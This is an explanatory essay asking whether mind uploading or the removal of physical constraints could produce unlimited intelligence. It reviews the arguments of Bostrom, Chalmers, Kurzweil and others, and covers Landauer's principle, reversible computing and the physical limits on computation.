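# Can mind uploading or the removal of physical constraints produce unlimited intelligence?

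## What uploading is supposed to achieve and what the critics deny

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical procedure for scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. The running model is called an upload, or emulation. In a 2008 roadmap quoted by Shores (2009), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set a standard for success, which is that the model should "behave in essentially the same way as the original brain" when run on suitable hardware.

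Some futurists see uploading as one way to reach superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. (This wording follows Bostrom's 2014 book, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises.) People sometimes draw a stronger conclusion, that nothing would constrain a mind without a brain, so its intelligence could grow without limit. Critics answer that a computer is as physical as a brain and needs energy, time and space, so uploading only exchanges one set of limits for another. Both sides can be right, depending on what "without limit" means.

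### How a brain would become a program

Bostrom's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) outlines how uploading would work. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then extract the connections between the neurons and build a three-dimensional map. Programmers would combine the map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large enough computer. Bostrom thinks this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, which is much of its appeal, since nobody would have to understand intelligence in order to copy it.

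Slicing the brain destroys the original. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also describes a gradual version, in which tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to simulate them and then replace them, until no biological neurons are left. A third version would scan the brain from outside and leave it intact, but Chalmers knew of no emerging technology that could do this.

All of these rely on substrate independence, the thesis that the same mental process can run on different physical materials if the right organisation is kept. Philosophers dispute whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. How intelligent it could become is a separate question, at least if one measures intelligence by what a system can do.

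### What the copy is for

A faithful copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses this point to show that emulation is not clearly a path to greater-than-human intelligence. Past a certain level of accuracy, better scanning and modelling make an emulation more faithful but no more intelligent. The hope of greater intelligence therefore rests on what people can do with a program but not with a biological brain.

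One can run it faster. In the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book, Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the connections between neurons at about 200 operations per second, at least a million times slower than electronics. An emulation with a million-fold speed-up would get through a year of thinking in about half a minute. (The ratio of switching speeds does not guarantee that speed-up, since simulating one event in a neuron may take a great many electronic steps.)

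An upload can also be copied. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists lossless copying among the advantages of digital minds, because a copy includes the memory state as well as the code and so keeps everything the original has learned. That passage is about AI systems, but an upload is also a program. Given a thousand times the hardware, an emulated mathematician with ten years of training in topology could become a thousand trained topologists.

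Chalmers suggests that engineers might also modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or study the simulations to learn how cognition works and then build something better. This is the vaguest item and probably the most important, because it could change the kind of thinking and not only its speed. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, while a quality superintelligence can do things that no human mind could do at any speed. Bostrom's book adds a collective form, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises as many smaller intellects that work together and do best on tasks that split into parallel parts.

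Two decades earlier, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge drew much the same distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach one human insight even after a thousand years of dog life, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different. Copying and accelerating a mind leads most directly to speed superintelligence, and making many copies to collective superintelligence, but quality superintelligence requires someone to know what to rewire.

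### Two escapes

"Removing the constraints" on a mind can refer to biological constraints or to physical limits. Biological constraints are particular to brains, such as the size of the skull, a power supply of about 20 watts, and signals that travel at a few hundred feet per second. Physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information, apply to any computer, whatever it is made of.

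Uploading offers an escape from biological constraints. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to dispense with their biological core entirely, and Kurzweil holds that biology will never match what engineers will be able to build. Neither claim implies that an upload would escape physical limits. It would still run on a machine that has a size and a temperature, and signals would take time to cross that machine.

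Uploading and removing physical constraints are easy to confuse because an upload might live in a simulated world, where the programmers choose the physics. They could leave out gravity or let messages arrive instantly by the simulated clock. But the simulation still has to run on physical hardware. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of uploads in a virtual world and points out that real machines in real factories must make the computers it runs on. With a fixed supply of hardware, the inhabitants would find it hard or impossible to build themselves faster computers inside the simulation, however they rewrote its rules. They would want more hardware from outside and would compete for it.

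Some of the rhetoric is easy to misread. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil speaks of intelligence that can "overrule" physical forces, but the same passage makes clear that he means manipulating them skilfully within the laws of physics, much as an aeroplane flies despite gravity.

### Three readings of "unlimited"

A mind's intelligence at time t, on any chosen scale, can be written I(t). It is strictly unbounded if, for every finite level L, I(t) exceeds L at some time. This is the literal meaning of "unlimited" or "infinite", and it has a fast and a slow version. In the fast version, I(t) passes every level before some fixed date, which mathematicians would call a singularity. In the slow version, I(t) is finite at every date but eventually passes any given level, provided time is endless.

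A weaker reading is that intelligence has no practical ceiling, meaning that a maximum exists but is so high that nobody has reason to plan around it. An even weaker reading is that intelligence could go far above ours, which is all that superintelligence requires. That could be true even if minds reach a ceiling, provided the ceiling is high.

Intelligence could keep improving forever without becoming unlimited in the strict sense. Chalmers mentions a case in which one generation of machines gains 10 per cent in intelligence, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation is smarter than the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

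Whether intelligence can be infinite also depends on the scale used to measure it. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose skill I rises towards the perfect score of 1. If the same program is measured by 1/(1 − I), its "intelligence" goes to infinity, although it has only become very good at chess. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, and that seems right, because a claim of infinite intelligence is weak if it depends on changing the scale.

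### Who has claimed what

The idea of runaway growth in intelligence predates the idea that uploads might drive it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

The idea took its lasting form in Good's 1965 article, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence "far behind". This compares machine intelligence with ours but does not imply that it would be infinite. Good's machine is also designed rather than copied from a brain. Other passages in organism.earth's collection of quotations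 from Good show that he assumed the machine would be physical. He expected it to need massive parallelism despite a million-fold advantage in pulse speed, and he wrote that it would have to represent meaning "in some physical form."

Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so, intimate human-computer interfaces, and improvements to human biology. Uploading is not among them. He speaks of an "exponential runaway", but an exponential curve is finite at every date, and the singularity in his title is a point beyond which our models of the future stop working. He also describes how the singularity might fail to happen because hardware progress levels off when nobody can automate the design work it requires.

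Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the subject, comes closest to describing the resulting intelligence as limitless. He expects nanorobots to scan the brain from inside, after which engineers could recreate the mind in a more capable material. He predicts that nonbiological intelligence in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. Yet in the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) denies that computation, memory or any other measurable attribute will reach infinite levels. He puts a "decidedly finite" ceiling on what the universe can support, and says only that such an intelligence "may appear infinite for all practical purposes" to us, which is the second reading almost word for word. Shortly afterwards he speculates that if our descendants could create and colonise other universes, their intelligence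 could exceed any specific finite level, which does amount to the strict reading.

Chalmers shows how a literal infinity would have to arise. Suppose that every two years of a machine's own working time yield a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. In outside time, the design periods last two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Infinitely many generations fit into that time, and intelligence passes every finite level. The doubling of speed is the speed explosion, a feedback loop in which faster minds design faster computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a version of it in 1996 that ends with the word "Singularity", but later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers rejects the infinite conclusion because relativity and quantum mechanics rule it out, and finite energy would rule it out even in a classical universe.

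He defends the third reading and is careful not to make it depend on infinity. His argument relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He is willing to restrict this assumption to a limited number of steps, such as a hundred. If percentage increases in intelligence are meaningful, a hundred steps of 10 per cent would multiply it about 14,000 times, and the process could then stop.

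Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. He thinks physics will likely prevent a singularity.

Bostrom's 2014 position is similar. He writes that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of any biological cortex, however enhanced, which presupposes that machines have limits. He also notes with relief that it is physically impossible to build enough computing power to run AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. He expects that attempts to emulate a brain would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone produced a faithful copy.

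Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They write that even such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that growth in finite systems typically follows an S-curve, levelling off long before it reaches a singularity.

Among these writers, the strict claim appears only as a hypothetical that its author withdraws or as speculation about other universes. None of them expects uploading alone to make it true.

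### The critics' argument

The objection to unlimited intelligence goes as follows.

1. Thinking is, or requires, information processing.
2. All information processing is physical.
3. Every physical process has finite speed, storage and energy.
4. So no mind, uploaded or not, is strictly unbounded.

A believer in uploading cannot easily deny premise 1. Uploading transfers the organisation of the brain's processing to a computer, so if thinking needed anything more, the upload would lack it. Chalmers notes that a dualist could deny the premise, but such a dualist has no reason to expect uploading to work. The physicist Roger Penrose, by contrast, holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Those processes would still be physical, so the argument could skip premise 1 and start from the brain's physics.

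Premise 2 means that information exists only as the state of some physical thing, and that operations on it require physical resources. The best-known example is Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Under Premise 3, these requirements set upper limits on the operations, and physicists have calculated these limits.

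There is a gap between 3 and 4. Even if every physical process is finite, they may not all stay below one common bound, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. A mind that could go on adding matter and energy for ever could be finite at every moment and still outgrow every level. This is the slow version of the strict reading, and Kurzweil tries to exploit the gap by appealing to other universes. To close it, the critic needs a stronger form of premise 3, which says that there is a single finite limit on the resources any mind could ever command. Whether that is true depends on cosmology as much as on computers.

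The conclusion does follow from the stronger premise, on almost any measure of intelligence. A mind that never has more than N bits of storage has at most 2^N distinct internal states. If its possible inputs and outputs are also finite in number, there are only finitely many programs it could be, and a cap on speed prevents it from compensating by running faster. Any measure that gives each of these programs a finite score therefore has a highest score. Hutter's relabelling trick avoids this maximum only by giving some finite machine an infinite score.

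Most of the advocates accept the conclusion. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints a reply in which Kurzweil addresses what he calls the "criticism from Malthus", which holds that exponential trends run out of resources, that there will not be enough energy, and that computers as dense as he forecasts would be as hot as the sun. He concedes that exponential trends reach an asymptote but disputes its height, which he puts at trillions of trillions of times the power of biological intelligence.

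### The further step

Some critics want more than this. They conclude that superintelligence itself is out of reach, for uploads or for any machine. The four-step argument cannot deliver that, because the existence of a ceiling tells us nothing about where the ceiling is. The speed of light limits aircraft and horses alike, and aircraft are still much faster than horses. To get from "finite" to "not far above human", a critic has to add at least one further premise, and the candidates are these:

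- Human intelligence already lies at or near the highest level that any physical system can reach.
- An upload must reproduce the physics of the brain in such fine detail that it loses any advantage in speed or cost over the brain itself.
- A superintelligence would need more energy and hardware than any civilisation could supply.
- Beyond roughly the human level, additional speed, memory and copies stop producing additional intelligence.
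- The problems that matter most wait on slow experiments, missing information or computations that no one can carry out, so that a better mind would gain little on them.

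## What it means to say that information is physical

The critics' premise that all information processing is physical combines three claims of unequal strength: that every piece of information exists as the state of some physical thing, that erasing information releases some minimum amount of heat, and that what a program does depends on the hardware that runs it.

The claim that information needs a physical carrier is the hardest to dispute. A phone number can be ink on paper, charge in a memory chip or, presumably, a pattern of connections among neurons, but nobody has ever found one that existed without something physical. In *Information Physics of Intelligence*, Xu and Li (2025) define information as a mapping from the state of whatever the information is about to the state of a physical carrier. They say that making this mapping always uses some energy and time. They also allow one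 meaning to have several carriers, provided that no carrier has two meanings at once, so information need not stay in the same material.

### Why erasing a bit produces heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, made the claim about erasure in 1961. The simplest case is a memory that holds a single bit, such as a particle that can rest in either of two equal hollows with a barrier between them, surrounded by a fluid at temperature T. The bit is 0 if the particle is in the left hollow and 1 if it is in the right. Resetting the memory means getting the particle into the left hollow by the same procedure wherever it started. (A procedure that first checked the bit would have to store the answer, and that record would then need erasing too.) *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives the energy required as follows.

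1. Before the reset, the two states are equally likely, so the entropy of the memory is k ln 2.
2. After the reset, only one state is possible, so the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. The memory has lost k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q is at least kT ln 2.

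At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for about 350 billion billion erasures. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, put the energy of a switching operation in the computers of their time at about 1,000 kT, around 1,400 times the minimum.

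Ordinary logic discards information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random, two bits go in and about 0.81 bits come out. A gate that does not keep its inputs therefore loses about 1.19 bits per operation on average, and the minimum heat it releases is proportional to that loss. The derivation of this minimum does not depend on the material, so it applies to neurons as much as to transistors.

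The figure of kT ln 2 assumes two equal hollows and a reset that always works. If the reset succeeds only with probability p, the minimum is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. That is zero at p = 1/2, when the procedure has erased nothing, and about 0.49 kT at p = 0.95. With unequal hollows, the work can also fall below kT ln 2, as it did in one experiment reported in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). In every case the entropy still has to go somewhere, but it need not leave as heat. Charles Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) that it can also go into disordering something else in the environment.

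### Tests on single particles

For half a century nobody could check the principle, because the heat was too small to measure directly. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces acting on the particle.

Antoine Bérut and his co-workers published the first test in 2012, and the 2015 paper is a fuller account. They used a laser to hold a silica bead, about two micrometres across, in water. The laser jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, creating two wells about a micrometre apart where the bead could settle. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the sample cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the side representing 0, and then brightened the laser again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. The average heat fell as the procedure got slower, and a curve through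 the best-tuned versions levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.69 kT.

That is close, but each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT. The bead could also slip back while the barrier was rising, so no more than about 95 per cent of the resets succeeded, and the researchers averaged over only the successful runs. They also left out the heat from raising and lowering the barrier, which they estimated by simulation at about a tenth of the limit.

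Jun and colleagues dealt with most of this by using a feedback trap. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, a computer calculated the force that two hollows would exert there, and electrodes applied it. Because the hollows existed only in software, the team could make the barrier high enough (13 kT) that the particle almost never slipped back. For full erasure, the average work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the limit of slow cycles.

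They also ran a control that lowered and raised the barrier as before but left out the tilt that pushes the particle to one side. The particle then had two possible final states as well as two possible initial ones, so the cycle erased nothing, and the limit came out at 0.05 kT. This is the better evidence for Landauer's principle, because the particle was of the same kind and the handling nearly identical, yet the limit fell almost to zero when nothing was erased. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result in electronics, where moving charge across a resistor without erasing known information dissipated far less than kT ln 2.

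In both particle experiments, some single runs released less heat than the minimum, and a few even absorbed heat from the water. The principle limits only the average, so a machine that erases billions of bits cannot rely on chance to stay below the minimum.

### Computing without erasing

If erasure is the only operation that must release heat, a computer that never erased anything might avoid releasing any. *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) recounts that Landauer considered this idea but gave up on it because a record of every operation would soon fill the memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a solution. The machine runs the calculation forward and keeps its intermediate results. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backward, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state. Only the input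 and the answer remain, and no step has merged two possible states into one.

Charles Bennett concludes that only destroying information must dissipate a minimum amount of energy, and that measuring, copying and computing need not. Xu and Li disagree, and derive a minimum of kT ln 2 for every bit that a system transmits. But their derivation treats committing a bit to a carrier as equivalent to erasing one, which Bennett denies, and the resistor experiment fits Bennett's view better. So a critic who assumes that every step of thought must dissipate at least kT ln 2 is misusing Landauer's principle.

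The most obvious drawback of reversible computing is its slowness. In most designs, the heat per step approaches zero only as the speed does. (Bennett also describes idealised "ballistic" computers, made of colliding balls, that run at constant speed without dissipating any energy, but only if they are isolated from all outside noise.) Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. If this refers to power, twice as many chips at half the speed would do the same work for half the power. This helps with tasks that can be split into parallel parts, but a single chain of thought would run slower.

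Reversible computing also needs extra memory. Bennett's first scheme stores every intermediate state, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the calculation. Later schemes save only occasional checkpoints and recompute the rest. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) analyses these schemes as a game with pebbles on a line. Each pebble is a saved state, and the machine can reversibly add or remove one only while the state just before it is also in memory. With S pebbles, the machine can complete at most 2^(S−1) segments of a calculation and finish with no intermediate states left in memory. One more pebble doubles that limit but nearly triples the number of moves needed to reach it. With eight pebbles the limit is 128 segments, which Bennett's recursive method covers in 3⁷, or 2,187, moves.

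Sources disagree about how serious this is. Bennett writes that the reversible version of a program need not use much more time or memory than the original. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* calls the extra memory unacceptable. If a program uses S memory cells, Bennett's simulation of it may need on the order of S², so a million cells could become a trillion. Other methods use less memory but can take exponentially longer.

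When memory and time are limited, erasing occasionally can save energy. Suppose a reversible move uses one unit of energy, erasing a checkpoint uses eight, and memory can hold four checkpoints. Thumann and Soloveichik find that, on a long calculation, the schedule that uses the least energy advances four segments with nine reversible moves and then erases one checkpoint. This uses 17 units, less than half the 36 needed to erase at every segment, but the energy still grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. If erasing uses less energy than a reversible move, the best schedule erases everything, and extra memory saves no energy.

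A mind that kept learning forever with a fixed amount of memory would face a simpler form of the same problem. Once its memory was full, it would have to overwrite something to store each new experience.

Hardware errors add to the entropy a computer must get rid of. Bennett notes that most discussions leave these errors out, and that the thermodynamics of error correction "appears to be in its infancy". Correcting an error takes several faulty states to a single correct one, which is a form of erasure, so a machine that makes errors at a steady rate must get rid of entropy at a steady rate, even if its program is fully reversible.

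Practical reversible computing is only starting. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports on Ice River, a test chip from Vaire that combines reversible logic with gradual voltage changes. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. This is far short of the savings possible in theory, and chips of this type are slow.

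### Do the proofs hold?

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for years that the usual proofs of Landauer's principle are faulty. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he objects to the first step of the derivation above, which counts our ignorance of the bit as entropy of the memory.

Norton's counterexample is a box that contains one molecule and has a partition down the middle. When the partition is removed, the one-molecule gas spreads irreversibly through the box, so its entropy must increase. But if our not knowing which side the molecule was on had already given the gas as much entropy as a molecule free to roam the whole box, removing the partition would leave the entropy unchanged. So our ignorance cannot have added any thermodynamic entropy. Norton traces the mistake to a constant in the standard formula for entropy,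 which physicists routinely drop but must keep when comparing a molecule confined to one side with one that can roam the whole box.

He then derives the same minimum in another way. Physicists represent the possible conditions of a system as a volume in "phase space", the space of all positions and momenta, and the laws of mechanics preserve such volumes as the system evolves. If a reset brings both 0 and 1 to one final condition, surroundings included, the final volume must be at least as large as the two initial volumes together. If those two are equal, the volume at least doubles and the entropy rises by at least k ln 2. Norton calls this strong erasure. If the surroundings end up slightly different depending on what the bit was, the erasure is weak and this argument gives no minimum, but the information has only moved to another carrier.

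Norton also objects that the minimum hardly matters, because overcoming thermal fluctuations creates more entropy. At molecular scales, any process can undo itself by chance. If a process creates entropy ΔS, the odds of finding it completed rather than undone are e^(ΔS/k) to 1. A reset that created k ln 2 of entropy would have only 2 to 1 odds of being complete. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k of entropy, and odds of a million to 1 require about 14k.

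The philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, replies to Norton with a proof that takes fluctuations into account. He shows that if one procedure sends n distinguishable states to the same final state, the average dissipation over those states is at least k ln n. He also argues that a slow enough process can bring average dissipation as close to zero as one likes, even if single runs vary wildly. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) mentions that Jordan and Manikandan also disagreed with Norton in a 2019 reply, finding the principle easy to derive from basic physics. Myrvold does grant Norton that if every process at the molecular scale had to dissipate far more than k ln 2, the theorem would place no additional limit on erasure.

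Part of the disagreement seems to be about which energy use to count. Myrvold treats the outside controls, such as movable walls and electric fields, as given, and leaves out the energy needed to run them. The experimenters do much the same. The laser that lit the particle in the feedback trap had a power of 5 milliwatts, or 0.15 joules over a 30-second cycle, which is more than 10¹⁹ times the work done on the particle. The measured 0.71 kT is good evidence about the particle, but we cannot tell from it how much energy a complete, self-contained machine would need.

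Neither side supports the hope that thought could require no physical resources. If Norton is right, computing at molecular scales dissipates more energy than Landauer's principle implies. This would also be true of reversible computers, because fluctuations disturb every process at that scale, whether or not it erases information.

### The charge of computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, also argues that a program's behaviour depends on its hardware. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he accuses AI theorists of reviving the dualism of Descartes, who held that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, theorists who discuss how intelligent software is without saying what runs it treat the software as the mind and the hardware as the body. He calls this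 computational dualism.

Bennett's main example is the ideal agent AIXI, which prefers the simplest explanation of what it has observed and measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce the observations. But that length depends on the machine the program is written for. Bennett concedes that this hardly matters for pure prediction, where changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, but it matters a lot for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter found in 2015 that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only by a measure based on the same machine as AIXI, which undermined claims that it was optimal.

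Bennett generalises this with a loose formula, f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the world it acts in. We can observe the performance of the whole, and a claim about f₁ alone has no definite truth value until someone specifies f₂ and f₃.

This is right about bare programs, since the same string of bits can play chess on one processor and crash another. But a defender of uploading does not have to talk about bare programs. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for a successful emulation already refers to its behaviour on suitable hardware, and someone who predicts that an upload would outthink its original can specify the machine and the tasks. Bennett also says that Geoffrey Hinton's "immortal" computations, programs that can outlast any one machine, do not exist because software is only a configuration of hardware. That doesn't seem to follow,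 because a program that always needs some hardware can still outlast any one machine by moving to another.

Bennett then derives an upper bound on intelligence, which he equates with how efficiently a system generalises from examples. The bound depends on the system's "vocabulary", roughly the set of distinctions that its physical make-up can express, and no system with a finite vocabulary reaches it. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised". Such an intelligence may well be more limited than AIXI, but human brains also have finite vocabularies, and the proof does not show that they are near the bound.

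Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes a related argument against the idea of a mind that escapes physics altogether. Such a mind would need non-physical events that change what happens in the physical world, which is dualism again. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how something with no mass or location could move anything, and the same question applies here. Fox also quotes Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who ask why, if we found events with such effects, we would not just count them as a new kind of physical event.

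The argument works, but if "physical" covers anything that has physical effects, the premise that all information processing is physical is true almost by definition, and we can't derive any limits from it. Limits have to come from particular laws, such as the second law of thermodynamics, and Fox acknowledges that nobody yet knows all the laws of physics.

### Physical, but not tied to one material

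Advocates of uploading can accept nearly all of this. Every computation needs a physical system with enough distinguishable states that change in the right pattern, but many materials can provide one. This is called substrate independence, and it is compatible with all three claims about information. The carrier can change as long as there is one, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same for any material at a given temperature, and a program can run on different hardware if someone translates it.

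Fox gives the general principle behind this, the physical Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, any function a physical process can compute is also computable by a Turing machine, the simple idealised computer Alan Turing described in the 1930s. Nobody can prove the thesis, but Fox supports it by arguing that, as far as anyone knows, everything obeys quantum mechanics, quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers.

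If brains are physical, the thesis implies that a digital computer could in principle reproduce whatever functions they compute. It also implies that no upload, on any hardware, could compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The thesis does not settle how closely an upload would have to follow the brain's physics. Nor does it settle what resources an upload would need, since an ordinary computer may need exponentially more resources than the quantum system it simulates.

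The one-bit reset shows what can change when the same computation moves between materials. The particle figures come from the curve that Jun and colleagues fitted to their measurements, and the chip figures are for an ordinary processor of the same period.

| | Particle in a feedback trap | Conventional chip |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Either value becomes one chosen value | Either value becomes one chosen value |
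| What carries the bit | Which side the particle is on | A voltage |
| Minimum average heat at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| Energy used | About 1.4 kT, at the particle only | About 1,000 kT per switching operation |
| Time taken | 30 seconds | Less than a nanosecond |

The rule and the minimum heat are the same for both devices. The chip uses about 700 times as much energy as the particle, not counting the laser and computer that the particle needs, and is tens of billions of times faster. Someone who saw only the bit before and after, with no clock, could not tell which device had operated on it.

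Anything that acts in the world has to respond in time, though, which is why Michael Timothy Bennett's insistence on including the environment is useful here. A mind made of slowly dragged beads might compute the same answers as a human brain and still be unable to catch a ball or hold a conversation. Proponents of uploading hope that moving a mind from neurons to electronics would make it faster.

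## How much computation the laws of physics allow

An upload on electronic hardware might run much faster than a brain, but according to the third premise of the critics' argument, its speed, storage and energy would still be finite. Physicists have calculated upper limits on speed and storage from very general laws, without knowing what future computers will look like, and both limits are extremely high.

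### Energy and speed

A computer works by changing from one physical state to another. In quantum mechanics, two states are fully distinct if some measurement can always tell them apart. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that an isolated system takes at least h/(4E) to get from one state to a fully distinct one, where E is its average energy above its lowest possible energy and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

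The proof starts from the fact that a quantum state is a sum of components with different energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. As the components drift out of step, the state changes, and it is fully distinct from the starting state when the overlap between them is zero. If component n has energy Eₙ and weight pₙ, the overlap after time t is the sum of the terms pₙe^(−2πiEₙt/h). Using the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), Margolus and Levitin show that this sum cannot reach zero before t = h/4E. Earlier results used the spread of the energy instead of its average. Because the spread can be arbitrarily large even when the average is fixed, those results set no limit on a machine with a fixed average energy.

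A system that alternates between two states can reach the minimum time, which gives 4E/h changes per second. A system that passes through a long series of different states, as a computer does, can make only half as many changes, or about 3 × 10³³ per second for each joule. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, since each processor runs proportionally slower.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He divided the energy of a mass m, E = mc², by Planck's constant h to get mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that critics faulted this derivation, partly for misreading the energy-time uncertainty relation. But Bremermann's number is a quarter of the one Lloyd gets from Margolus and Levitin's theorem, so it was not far off.

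The theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinct state. Counting each such change as a step of computation requires a further assumption. In theory, some quantum computations could use arbitrarily little energy per step. A cap on their speed also depends on limits to how densely a machine can pack information and how quickly its parts can communicate.

### Storage and communication

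The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on information density. A sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. His argument relied on the fact that a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon. If an object held more information than this limit, dropping it into a black hole could remove more entropy from the outside world than the black hole gained, violating the second law of thermodynamics. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. A mind of that size and mass therefore has a finite number of possible states, whatever it is made of.

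The speed of light, c, limits how quickly the parts of a machine can communicate. A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R, or about a third of a nanosecond if the machine is ten centimetres across. This delay does not reduce the total number of operations, but it makes each part of the machine wait longer for results from the others.

### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applies these limits to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

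1. Its energy is mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. To use all of this for computing, the machine would have to convert its whole mass into energy.
2. At 4E/h, it performs at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. (The rate for long series of states would be half that.)
3. Its memory is largest when its energy takes the form with the highest entropy, which is roughly hot radiation. Radiation at temperature T in a volume V has energy π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³), so 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules in a litre means a temperature of about 590 million kelvin.
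4. The entropy of this radiation is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

The Bekenstein bound for the same machine is about 60 billion times higher, so it is a very loose limit on anything except a black hole.

Each bit in the laptop could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. A typical bit would flip nearly ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so distant parts would have to work independently for most of a calculation. Compressing the machine shortens the delay but reduces the memory. A one-kilogram black hole, the extreme case, could perform as many operations per second as the laptop but would hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about five million gigabytes. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether a black hole could compute at all, since that depends on an unfinished theory of quantum gravity.

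Lloyd does not expect anyone to build the laptop, whose memory he compares to "a little piece of the Big Bang". Its errors alone would probably make it unworkable. Correcting them would produce entropy that the machine would have to get rid of, and it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

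He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei stored one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic. This too is far beyond any known engineering. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would produce about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat by Landauer's principle, over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so nearly all the operations would have to be reversible.

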